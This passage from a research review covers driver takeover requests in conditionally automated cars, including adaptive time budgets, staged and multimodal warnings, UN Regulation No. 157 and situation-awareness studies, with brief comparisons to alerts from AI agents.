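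Somewhat better evidence comes from two-stage warnings, in which the first signal prepares the driver and the second calls for action. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) summarises an experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues that varied the interval between the two signals. Satisfaction rose and then fell as the interval grew. Drivers preferred 7 seconds, and with 9 they paid more attention to their non-driving task. The decline was in satisfaction and attention, and the finding concerns the gap between two warnings more than the length of a single one.

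Drivers might ignore an early request because they can't yet see a reason for it. Thirty seconds before reaching a blocked lane at 120 km/h, the car is still a kilometre away, and the driver looks up to see an open road and a car that is driving normally. After a few requests like that, the driver may well decide to finish an email before taking over. This delay is dangerous only if the car can neither repeat the request nor stop by itself.

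Users of AI agents could develop the same habit if they get needless alerts, which Google warns auto browse can send. An alert with no deadline can hardly come too early, but a user who keeps opening alerts and finding nothing to do has the same reason as the driver to stop looking.

### Budgets adapted to the driver

If a fixed time budget is too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others, the car could adjust it. The 2025 paper describes an experiment meant to show how. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people aged 18 to 72 each took over nine times at 100 km/h. Traffic was absent, moderate or dense, and a memory task during the automated drive was easy, harder or hardest. Three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" came 7 seconds before a collision site, and drivers had to change lanes to pass it. After each takeover, they used a slider to show how much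 more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way.

Nobody crashed. Denser traffic made drivers brake and steer harder, come closer to a collision and feel less satisfied, while the memory task had weaker effects and did not significantly change how hard they braked. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues sorted the takeovers by how long the driver had taken to act and fitted a line to the preferences:

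preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who acts after 2 seconds would therefore prefer a time budget of 7.9 seconds, and one who acts after 5 seconds would prefer 10.4. Faster and slower drivers differ far more in how long they take to act than in how much time they want afterwards. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds for the faster drivers and 5.30 seconds for the slower ones.

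Driving and satisfaction were best when the buffer was 5 to 6 seconds, and Liang and colleagues suggest this range as a target. But every driver had the same 7 seconds, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver took only 1 to 2 seconds to act. People who act that fast may be more skilful, or may have had an easier traffic situation, so the result does not show that a slow driver would do better if the car gave a longer buffer. It also does not show that buffers stop helping beyond 6 seconds, because a 7-second budget leaves almost no room for longer ones.

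Liang and colleagues derived a rule from the preferences. The car predicts the takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. Compared with what drivers said they wanted, the rule's average error was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. This is a mild test, since these drivers mostly wanted more than 7 seconds and any longer budget would have had an advantage. A fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds would have been a fairer comparison.

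The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 seconds gets 8.40. A working system would have to smooth out that step. More importantly, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, no driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget. Whether adaptation makes takeovers safer is still an open question.

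Adapting the warning time to the driver has limits. A car cannot warn of an obstacle before its sensors have recognised it, and when another vehicle cuts in suddenly, it has to issue the request at once, whoever is behind the wheel.

### Staged requests for planned exits

Many takeovers are predictable, such as when the driver is due to leave the motorway, so the car can choose when to request them and can repeat the request. It should give more warning for these takeovers than for emergencies, because drivers take longer to resume control when they are not in a hurry.

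*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports a simulator experiment with 32 drivers approaching motorway exits. Some requests to take over came in a single stage, while others came in three: information about the coming exit, then a warning, then a command to take over. The researchers also varied whether the car used speech, moving images or both.

With staged requests, drivers looked at the road sooner, resumed control faster and were better prepared when they did. They also trusted the system more and reported less mental workload. Drivers who waited for the final command before doing anything were among those who gained most, so they had apparently made some use of the earlier stages.

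This suggests a way around the problem of requests that come too early. The first stage requires no action, so a driver who sees an empty road has no reason to think it was a false alarm. The second and third stages alert any driver who has gone back to reading. J. Zhang's result with the 9-second interval indicates that the stages should not be too far apart.

### Alerts, instructions and information

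A request can be a bare alarm, tell the driver what to do, or describe the danger and leave the decision to the driver. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) compared all three using silent signals.

Their 40 participants travelled at 60 mph in the middle lane of a simulated three-lane motorway. A construction zone blocked the lane ahead, other cars followed on both sides, and the driver had to brake, pick the safer lane and steer into it. Each person did this 18 times. The signal was a picture on a display, a vibration in the seat, or both together, and it had one of three contents:

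- The plain alert was a red circle, or a vibration across the middle of the seat.
- The instruction was a green arrow towards the safer lane, or a vibration pattern in that direction.
- The information was a picture of a red car coming up from behind on one side, or a vibration moving along that side of the seat.

Drivers responded fastest to a picture combined with a vibration. They first touched the wheel or pedal after 1.38 seconds on average, compared with 1.61 for the picture alone and 1.65 for the vibration alone. They began to steer around the obstacle after 2.13 seconds, compared with 2.50 and 2.55.

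Drivers' first reaction was quickest after plain alerts, at 1.45 seconds, against 1.58 after information about the approaching car and 1.61 after instructions. But when the signal combined a picture with vibration, plain alerts also led to the most abrupt driving. Peak acceleration averaged 9.1 m/s² after a plain alert, 8.1 after an instruction and 7.6 after information. Chu and colleagues suggest that drivers who know where the danger is can plan the manoeuvre before starting it.

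The extra 0.13 seconds for information, about 3.5 metres of road at 60 mph, is a small delay beside the benefit. A plain alarm might still be better when the driver has only two or three seconds to respond. With more time, describing the danger looks like the better choice, provided the driver can understand the message. Drivers who had to interpret an instruction from seat vibration alone took 2.94 seconds to start steering, the slowest result in the experiment.

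Whether instructions or information work better is unsettled. Chu and colleagues found no reliable difference in how quickly drivers reacted to the two. Of the two earlier experiments they discuss, one with 24 people slightly favoured instructions and one with 21 slightly favoured information. Instructions can also be wrong, a risk Chu's study could not test because every request in it was correct. A car issues a request when it reaches the limit of what it can handle, which is also when its steering advice is most likely to be wrong.

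An AI agent's message can likewise be a plain alert, information or an instruction. "Check your task" is a plain alert, a message that the airline's site has raised the fare since the search began is information, and "approve the new fare" is an instruction. If users resemble drivers, the informative message will take them slightly longer to read, which hardly matters when there is no deadline, and will leave them better prepared for what they do next.

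More than 430 million people live with disabling hearing loss, and many of them drive. To imitate hearing loss, Chu and colleagues gave half of their participants earplugs and headphones playing white noise. These drivers did not differ significantly from the others on any measure. However, with 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, and people who have lived with hearing loss for years may scan the road differently from someone who has worn earplugs for an hour. There is firmer evidence that visual and tactile signals work better together than either does alone, so a request without sound can still use two senses.

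### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The request must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and how early it must come depends on the cause. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects the event.

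If the driver does nothing, the sequence runs like this:

1. At 0 seconds, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It keeps driving, and its own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
2. By 4 seconds at the latest, the car escalates the request. From then on it must include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
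3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s².
4. The car comes to a stop, in its lane or somewhere safer such as the hard shoulder. The system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until the next engine start.

A car approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, so that it does not have to stop in fast traffic if it can reach a better place.

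The 10 seconds are easy to misread as a guaranteed warning. They are the shortest time the car must wait before it starts to stop on its own, and a severe failure of the car or the system removes even that wait. For planned events, however, the rules do imply a minimum budget. Suppose the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s²:

- At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while braking. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, which at constant speed is a time budget of 14.5 seconds.
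- At 60 km/h the two distances are 167 and 35 metres, and the budget is 12.1 seconds.

A car that slows down while waiting could issue the request a little later, and one that brakes more gently would have to issue it earlier. Either way, the law gives drivers approaching an exit about twice the 7 seconds that became standard in experiments.

Unlike most of those experiments, the regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it may operate. A system approved for 120 km/h must recognise obstacles from at least 130 metres, a distance the car covers in less than 4 seconds at that speed. That is far too little time for a driver looking at a tablet, but enough for the car to brake. In Gold's scenario, a car that met the regulation would have had to avoid the accident whether or not its driver looked up.

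Drivers are still needed when the car can't cope, as after a severe failure, and according to the regulation, a system might not avoid every collision outside the cases defined there. To help ensure that somebody can respond, the car must monitor signs such as blinking and head movement. If it can't confirm that the driver is available from at least two of these signs within 30 seconds, it must give a warning. If the driver doesn't react within another 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. An unbuckled seat belt also triggers a request. These checks should detect some of the sleeping drivers whom experiments with alert volunteers leave out.

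The signal rules do not fully protect drivers with hearing loss. They let a carmaker start with a light and a sound and add vibration only after 4 seconds. Until then, a driver who cannot hear has to notice the light, and suspending the screen will not alert someone who is reading a book.

### The regulation that is on its way

A broader regulation is close to taking effect. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving systems in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) circulated the new regulation as draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave member countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had expected it to be in force about a month after the June adoption.

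The new rules require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News. They rely less on fixed pass-fail tests and more on a documented safety argument from the manufacturer and on monitoring the cars in use, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Shortly before the vote, the drafters were still changing the requirements for fallback, the car's response when it can't continue. If manufacturers have to justify the timing of their takeover requests in that safety argument, the weaknesses in the research on time budgets will become a practical problem for them.

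Regulation No. 157 will remain. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt a car from Regulation No. 157 only if the car's lane-keeping system already had approval under the new regulation.

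## What drivers know when the request comes

Even when a request is clear and comes in good time, the driver still has to find out what is happening on the road.

### Three levels of awareness on a motorway

The standard model of situation awareness, from the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. The driver travelling at 120 km/h towards a blocked lane might also have a van in the next lane, 25 metres behind and moving 5 metres per second faster.

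- Perception: the driver sees cones ahead and a van in the mirror.
- Comprehension: the driver understands that the lane is closed, that this is why the car has requested a takeover, and that the van is catching up.
- Projection: the driver expects the van to be alongside in about 5 seconds and decides to let it pass before changing lanes.

Endsley numbers these levels 1 to 3, but they are unrelated to Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. Each of Endsley's levels depends on the one before. A driver who sees the van but thinks it is keeping pace will expect the gap to stay open and may steer into it.

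The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) applies the model to takeovers. Ideally, before taking control, drivers would check their mirrors, work out why the car has issued the request and decide whether to brake or speed up. In practice, many take control first and work out the rest while driving.

### Slower decisions after automation

The phrase "out of the loop" is older than research on automated cars. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1972 patent on aircraft control, which described a computer directing the planes while the human controller was left out of the loop. In the late 1970s and 1980s, researchers found that pilots who had not been flying by hand were slower to notice changes in how the aircraft handled.

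Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether a loss of awareness could explain such delays. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices. Across five levels of automation, participants decided alone, received suggestions, approved the system's choice before it acted, could only veto that choice, or had no say.

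The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer than those who had been deciding manually, and slower decisions were associated with lower awareness. Participants who had kept some control lost less awareness.

People who had left the decisions to the system still perceived the basic facts of the situation, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the choice they had to make. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can follow every step without comparing the options, which they would do if they had to choose the route themselves.

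If that is right, telling people to pay attention will not fully solve the problem. Leaving them some of the decisions may help more, which is why *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation. The approval condition resembles an AI agent that asks before submitting a form. But the participants were making decisions, not driving, so their delays cannot be used to estimate how many seconds a driver would need on a motorway.

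Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding the current situation. A takeover request solves only the first part. In a silent failure the driver must do both, so some researchers are working on displays that make such failures easier to notice.

### In, on and out of the loop

Merat and Seppelt's paper came from a working group of researchers from universities, carmakers and public bodies in Europe, North America and Japan. Even these specialists disagreed at first about what "the loop" was. Some writers used "out of the loop" for any driver who had stopped steering, others only for a driver who had stopped paying attention. The group therefore separated physical control from monitoring:

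- In the loop: the driver controls the car and monitors the driving situation.
- On the loop: the driver monitors the situation but does not control the car.
- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not they control the car.

Merat and colleagues define monitoring as looking at the road and understanding what is happening and how it will develop, which involves all three of Endsley's levels. The driver must also keep track of what the automation is doing. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as regions on a continuum, since a driver can follow the traffic more or less closely.

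Someone who grabs the wheel at a takeover request without looking around has stopped the takeover clock but is still out of the loop.

Merat and colleagues leave it to future studies to determine whether a driver can safely go straight from being out of the loop to being in the loop, or needs some time on the loop in between.

### When automation raises awareness

Automation does not always leave drivers knowing less. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload and situation awareness* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combines a meta-analysis with a narrative review of simulator and road studies. It compares manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which handles only speed and distance, and with automation that also steers.

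Both kinds of automation free some of the driver's attention. Drivers who were instructed or motivated to look for things around them could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers, but those who turned to non-driving tasks became less aware.

This result is compatible with the navigation experiment, in which people lost awareness simply by letting the system decide, if the two concern different levels of awareness. A driver who doesn't have to steer can perceive more objects, while the participants in the navigation experiment lost comprehension. No one has shown that this is the whole explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that a driver who notices everything is ready to take over.

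Drivers also find it hard to keep watching. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which 27% of people supervising an automated car showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those watching videos or reading on a tablet. In another, by Feldhütter and colleagues, drivers looked at the road less as automated drives got longer. A driver who is reading may therefore be more awake than one who is trying to monitor, but know less about the traffic.

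### How many seconds it takes to reconstruct a scene

Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how quickly people can form a mental picture of traffic they have not been following. Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people aged 20 to 31 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat, with working mirrors. The participants' own car stayed in the middle lane at about 100 km/h, with four or six other cars around it.

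Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Participants then placed the other cars on an overhead view of the road and marked whether each was going slower, faster or at the same speed as their own car.

Participants counted the cars, placed them and judged their relative speed more accurately after watching longer clips. Most of the improvement in counting came in the first 7 seconds, and most of the improvement in placing came in the first 12. Errors in relative speed were still falling between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip.

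Because the clips differed in difficulty, Lu also showed two groups the same 24 traffic situations in clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times. The group with the longer version judged speeds better in 23 of the 24 situations. It also did better on counting in 21 situations and on positions in 20.

The figure of 7 seconds for counting is less firm than it looks, because errors still fell between the 7-second and 20-second clips, by about half a standard deviation of the differences between each person's own scores. The drop missed the strict significance threshold Lu used to allow for 15 comparisons between clip lengths, but that doesn't show that learning had stopped. Similarly, despite the 20-second result for speeds, people knew something about them earlier. They improved from the first seconds onwards and were still improving when the experiment ended.

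### Why speeds take longer than positions

A driver can tell from a single glance where a car is, but not how its distance is changing. To judge its speed, the driver has to watch the car for a while or compare two glances.

Suppose a car is 60 metres ahead and 1.25 metres per second slower, the smallest speed difference in the clips. Its apparent width grows in proportion as the distance shrinks:

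- After 1 second it is 58.75 metres away and looks 2% wider.
- After 7 seconds it is 51.25 metres away and looks 17% wider.
- After 12 seconds it is 45 metres away and looks 33% wider.

A 2% change is easy to miss, and a driver who divides 12 seconds evenly among six cars has only 2 seconds for each. Comparing two glances several seconds apart would show a bigger change, but the driver would have to remember the first glance.

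Lu suggests that people first locate the cars and then begin to track them. Eye-tracking data from 21 of the participants fit this account. Early in the clips, they divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors. From about 7 seconds on, they looked more at the road and less and less often at the mirrors.

Drivers who act early may therefore know where most of the surrounding vehicles are but misjudge what will happen next. The driver in the motorway example might know that the van is 25 metres back but not have watched it long enough to see that it is catching up.

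### From watching clips to taking over

Drivers in most takeover experiments act in well under 7 seconds. If they learn at the same rate as the people watching clips, they are steering with a very incomplete understanding of the traffic situation.

But a driver may not need to know where every car is. Someone who wants to move left can ignore a car far ahead in the right-hand lane. Gugerty, whose method Lu adapted, found in an earlier experiment that when there are many cars to recall, people remember the most hazardous ones best. A score that counts every car equally could therefore underestimate how well a driver is prepared for the next manoeuvre.

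Other features of the experiment probably made the task easier than a real takeover. Participants looked at the screen from the start, had nothing to put down and did not have to drive. The Department for Transport describes a study by Vogelpohl and colleagues in which distracted drivers took control quickly but glanced at a side mirror or the speedometer up to 5 seconds later than undistracted drivers.

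In a second experiment, Lu tested whether people could use what they saw. 32 people watched similar clips, some of which ended with a car ahead slowing to a stop in their lane. They had to choose between leaving the automation on, braking, and swerving left or right. In the dangerous clips, people chose correctly only 75% of the time after 9 seconds of viewing.

The hazard made people worse at reconstructing the rest of the traffic only in the 1-second clip, where the car ahead kept them from checking the rear-view mirror. With so little time, people may see the obstacle but miss the car that makes swerving dangerous.

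Hazards that are not yet visible are harder still, because the driver has to anticipate them. Lu cites a simulator study by Samuel and colleagues that compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a possible pedestrian hazard as reliably as they did when driving manually.

One remedy is to ask drivers to watch the road before asking them to take over. In another of Lu's experiments, 41 drivers in a simulator approached zebra crossings. In one condition, the car issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before the crossing, then a takeover request 5 seconds before a collision if pedestrians stepped out. In the other, it issued only the takeover request. With the monitoring request, drivers looked at the road in response, handled the takeover better, and reported less workload and more trust.

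In Merat's terms, the first request put drivers on the loop and the second put them in the loop. The experiment does not show that two requests work better than a single early one, because drivers in the monitoring condition also had about 7 seconds' more notice. But two requests let the car use uncertain information. It can prompt the driver to pay attention when it detects a crossing, without making the driver take over each time nobody is there.

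### Where drivers look after the request

The UK government's experiment followed drivers for longer than most studies do. The analysis covers 87 people who used simulators, 63 at University College London and 24 at Loughborough University. Each completed eight automated drives of 2 to 4 minutes. They had no task on two of the drives, and on the other six they watched a film, played Tetris on a phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn.

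They then heard a beep and saw a written request to take control. They had 30 seconds to do so, then drove manually for another 30 seconds. The table shows how long, on average, they looked at different places between the request and the end of the manual drive.

| Where drivers looked | UCL | Loughborough |
|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | 23.77 s | 21.57 s |
| Speedometer | 1.75 s | 1.63 s |
| Non-driving task | 0.53 s | 0.91 s |
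| Screen with the takeover message | 0.35 s | 0.38 s |
| Right-hand mirror | 0.36 s | 0.31 s |
| Rear-view mirror | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |

Drivers spent only about 0.6 seconds looking at these two mirrors, and five people never looked at them in any of their drives. The Department for Transport concludes that drivers rarely used mirrors to rebuild awareness. It also suggests that the screen should show why the car issued the request, because drivers looked at it even though it showed only the instruction to take control.

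The mirror result is worrying but hard to interpret. Drivers were in the slow lane and had to adjust their speed rather than change lanes, and none of the simulated cars overtook or changed lanes, so any drivers who judged that they had little reason to look behind them were right. Every drive also began with automation, so there is no manual drive for comparing how often the same people normally check their mirrors.

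The study also used drivers' speed as a sign of comprehension. In one scenario they had to slow down for roadworks, and in the other they had to speed up as a traffic jam cleared. At UCL, 16.6% of drivers did not reach the target speed, compared with 10.4% at Loughborough. These drivers may not have understood why they were driving again, or they may have chosen another speed.

The roadworks times show that such a measure can depend heavily on the simulator. After playing Tetris, drivers took 19.0 seconds to reach the target speed at UCL and 3.6 seconds at Loughborough. After no task, they took 18.9 and 2.6 seconds. The difference between the laboratories is many times larger than the difference between playing Tetris and having no task, so these times are weak evidence of how the game affected awareness.

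Many people did not finish with their phones before driving, which was a clearer sign of incomplete attention. At UCL, 88% of those playing Tetris started driving without fully stopping the game and putting the phone away, compared with 17% at Loughborough. Some could not switch the game off, and its music kept playing as they drove.

The procedure may explain part of the difference. At UCL, drivers got control as soon as they pressed a pedal or turned the wheel by more than 5 degrees. At Loughborough, they first had to say "Ready to drive", which may have prompted them to put the phone down. Their average takeover time after the game was about 0.7 seconds longer, a small delay worth accepting if they were then paying attention to the road. However, the experiment was not designed to test this, and the Loughborough group was small.

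### Tasks that keep the mind busy

A mentally demanding task may leave a driver slow to make sense of the traffic even if it has no clear effect on takeover time.

*Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three tasks in a simulator. Eighteen drivers listened to music, watched entertainment videos, or read news and summarised it aloud, each on both a motorway and a city road. The news task is closer to work than to entertainment because the driver has to read, understand and speak.

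Drivers rated their awareness lower and their workload generally higher after summarising news than after listening to music. They also paid more attention to the task and less to the road. Takeover times hardly differed between news and video (standardised difference 0.09), although drivers tended to take over more slowly after either than after music.

The study is small, with usable takeover times from only 12 or 13 drivers for each comparison. Liu and colleagues also report that drivers were slower to look back at the road after the news task, but part of the evidence is gaze maps from three people. The results fit the view that mental work can reduce awareness without adding much to takeover time, but they are too limited to establish it.

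### Why measures of awareness disagree

The most direct way to measure what drivers know is the freeze probe. The experimenter pauses the simulation, blanks the screen and asks questions such as how many cars are nearby, which one is closing in and what will happen next. Researchers can then check the answers against the actual traffic. In several fields, people who answer more accurately perform the task better.

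But the method measures awareness only at the moment of the pause, and people may forget what they knew a second earlier. It can also change what it measures, because participants who expect questions about the cars behind them are likely to check their mirrors more often. Lu's reconstruction task is a variation on the freeze probe and has the same weaknesses.

Eye tracking avoids the interruption. It records when drivers look back at the road and which mirrors they check, but a driver can look at the van without registering that it is catching up. Pupil size is even harder to interpret. The Department for Transport treats a faster change in pupil size as a sign of mental load or stress, which might mean that the driver is rebuilding awareness or struggling to do so. After some activities, the UCL and Loughborough results showed opposite effects.

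The simplest method is to ask drivers to rate their own awareness. Questionnaires can cover all three levels and cost almost nothing, but drivers cannot report a car they never noticed.

These methods often produce different results for the same people. In Lu's clip experiment, average ratings of whether there had been enough time rose with clip length, so the ratings reflected which conditions were hard. But participants who felt short of time did not make significantly more errors than the others, so the ratings did not identify which people were badly informed.

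Gaze measures were no better at identifying badly informed drivers. Neither the frequency of mirror glances nor the share of time looking at the road correlated significantly with accuracy, though with only 21 participants the study could have missed a moderate relationship. By contrast, in an experiment by Kunze and colleagues, cited by the Department for Transport, drivers who looked at each spot more briefly before the request had higher awareness scores.

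In the UK experiment, self-rated awareness did not differ significantly between activities. Before the roadworks, the average was slightly higher after a phone game than after doing nothing. But participants described the phone and puzzle tasks as much more absorbing than eating or drinking, and one said after Tetris "you kind of forget where you are".

Drivers filled in the questionnaire only after half a minute of manual driving. They may have rated how aware they felt by then, once they had recovered, so the questionnaire could easily have missed a lapse in the first few seconds. A freeze probe at the moment of takeover would have tested those seconds better, but it would have kept the researchers from observing the drive that followed.

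These limits matter for the availability checks in UN Regulation No. 157, which a driver can pass while absorbed in a film. The checks can show that someone is there to take the wheel, but not whether that person has seen the van. Merat and colleagues accept this for systems that require no supervision, where monitoring only needs to confirm that the driver is present and able to notice a request.

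## How well people drive just after taking over, and after long disuse

A driver who has noticed the van catching up still has to steer and brake well enough to let it pass. People may drive worse than usual for seconds or minutes after a takeover because they are readjusting to controlling the car. They may also lose skill through lack of practice if they let the car drive for months. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on the short-term problem and hardly any on the long-term one, at least in drivers.

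### What counts as driving well

Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers that measured both the timing and the quality of Level 3 takeovers. The table shows five of the measures those papers used.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the driver came to hitting something | It assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed | 17 |
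| Peak acceleration or braking | How abruptly the driver acted | Hard braking is sometimes the right response | 7 |
| Standard deviation of lane position | How much the car weaved | A deliberate lane change also raises it | 19 |
| Steering reversals | How often the driver corrected the steering | Frequent corrections can mean distraction or close attention | 8 |
| Crashes | Whether the takeover failed outright | Small experiments produce too few to compare | 7 |

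Time to collision accounts for speed as well as distance. A driver who swerves out of a blocked lane at 25 metres per second, 50 metres before the obstacle, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Another driver who has braked to 5 metres per second, 20 metres before the obstacle, has 4 seconds. The second driver is safer despite being closer, which is why researchers prefer this measure to distance.

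Crashes are the plainest sign of a bad takeover, but they are hard to use in an experiment. If one group of 20 drivers has two crashes and another has four, the difference could easily be chance. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, examined 36 simulator studies, all of which reported takeover times. Only nine reported time to collision, and only eight reported a crash rate. Researchers therefore know much more about how fast drivers respond than about how safely.

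Results are also hard to compare because researchers calculate the same measure in different ways. Cao and colleagues found that studies define time to collision, steering reversals and lane deviation inconsistently, and measure them over different stretches of driving.

### The first forty seconds

Drivers may need much longer to steer steadily than to make their first input. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, with data from 37 experienced drivers. The automation drove at up to 70 mph on a motorway with gentle curves. It switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. Drivers then steered for at least a minute before it came back on.

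For the first 10 seconds after taking over, drivers made few steering corrections and the car hardly weaved. Steering corrections and weaving then rose sharply, and settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. At the average speed in the six-minute drive, a car covers about 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds.

Merat and colleagues attribute the steadiness of the first 10 seconds to a lag before drivers really resumed control. The automation had left the car in the middle of its lane, so a driver could do very little for a while without drifting far. Drivers would presumably have acted sooner with an obstacle ahead.

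Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. When it switched off at six-minute intervals, drivers looked at the road more steadily and made more steering corrections, which the researchers took as a sign of better control. But lane position did not differ significantly between the two drives. In the second drive, the automation switched off only when people were already looking away, so they may have done worse because they were surprised, distracted or both.

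The Leeds experiment behind the well-known 40-second figure had no fully manual drive, so it cannot show whether drivers had returned to their normal standard by then or had merely stopped changing. Recovery time also depends on what is measured. In the American road recordings by Wang and Zhou, drivers closing on a vehicle ahead typically got that danger under control in about two seconds. Even so, the Leeds result is a good reason to keep recording after the first manoeuvre. The UK government's experiment followed drivers for only 30 seconds of manual driving, less time than the Leeds drivers took to settle.

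### Steering that has to be relearned

Some of this readjustment is physical. Suppose a driver hands over to the car in a traffic jam and takes back control at motorway speed. The same turn of the wheel now moves the car sideways much faster, and the driver has had no chance to get used to the change because the car was steering while it sped up.

Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, imitated this change in a real car on a test track. Kubota (2016) describes the procedure for Stanford News. In each run, the driver spent 15 seconds steering along a straight and through a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. Each of the 22 drivers did four runs at the normal steering ratio of 15:1, then ten at 2:1, then six more at 15:1.

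The steering ratio is the angle the driver turns the steering wheel divided by the angle the front wheels turn. At 15:1, turning the steering wheel 30 degrees turns the front wheels 2 degrees. At 2:1, it turns them 15 degrees, so the steering is 7.5 times as sensitive. In the simplest model of a turning car, which ignores tyre slip, sideways acceleration rises with the square of speed. In that model, changing the ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 increases sideways acceleration as much as going from 40 to about 110 km/h would, without the driver having steered in between.

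The researchers warned drivers about the change and let them try the new steering on the straight. Even so, the drivers' steering through the lane change differed clearly from before, and they wobbled as they corrected themselves. When the normal ratio returned, they had to adjust again and at first turned the wheel too little, but nobody left the course at any stage.

Kubota reports the researchers' explanation, which separates explicit from implicit learning. A driver can know that the steering is more sensitive and plan to turn the wheel less, but the learned movement adjusts only with practice. A better takeover request cannot fully solve this problem, because a driver who is told that the car is going faster still has to steer to recalibrate.

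Drivers did not need such a period when the researchers changed only the steering torque, which is how heavy the wheel feels. They also relearned the sensitive steering fairly quickly. According to McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, the extra corrections faded after ten repetitions, or about two and a half minutes of steering. That is still much longer than a driver has to avoid a blocked lane.

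### Bad driving or just a late start

Drivers tend to drive worse after taking over if they were busy with another task, especially one that uses the same resources as driving, such as the eyes and hands. Weaver and DeLucia (2020) found this in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, which pooled 51 experiments on Level 3 cars.

In their review, McDonald and colleagues report that drivers who had been doing another task came closer to a collision, steered more sharply and, in heavy traffic, crashed more often. Drivers did worse after using handheld devices than mounted ones. Hands-free tasks had little or no effect on takeover time, but drivers still controlled the car less well afterwards. A carmaker that tested only how fast people respond could therefore miss the decline in control.

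The two reviews agree less about remedies. McDonald and colleagues list several studies in which drivers with less warning came closer to a collision, crashed more or weaved more. Weaver and DeLucia found only weak evidence that short time budgets impair takeovers. They also found that giving drivers extra information had no effect, whereas McDonald and colleagues report that informative takeover requests generally led to safer braking decisions. Display design may explain part of this disagreement. In one experiment by Walch and colleagues, the display blocked the driver's view of the road for the whole time budget, and an average that includes displays like that is weak evidence of what a good one can do.

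Automation may make people drive badly, or it may only make them react late. The two are hard to tell apart because a driver who starts braking a second later has to brake harder, however skilled they are. McDonald and colleagues think this delay may explain much of the difference between automated and manual driving. Drivers respond to emergencies in broadly similar ways after both, but they respond later after automation.

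In Gold's small experiment, drivers taking over from automation drove more abruptly than manual drivers, even though the manual drivers had slightly less time left after their first input. This suggests, but cannot prove, that reacting late is not the only reason people drive abruptly after taking over.

### How a driver decides to brake

Computer models of drivers could help distinguish late reactions from bad driving. McDonald and colleagues favour evidence-accumulation models, in which drivers keep a running tally of signs that they need to act, and act when the tally reaches a threshold. The signs might include brake lights, a takeover request or the growing image of a car ahead.

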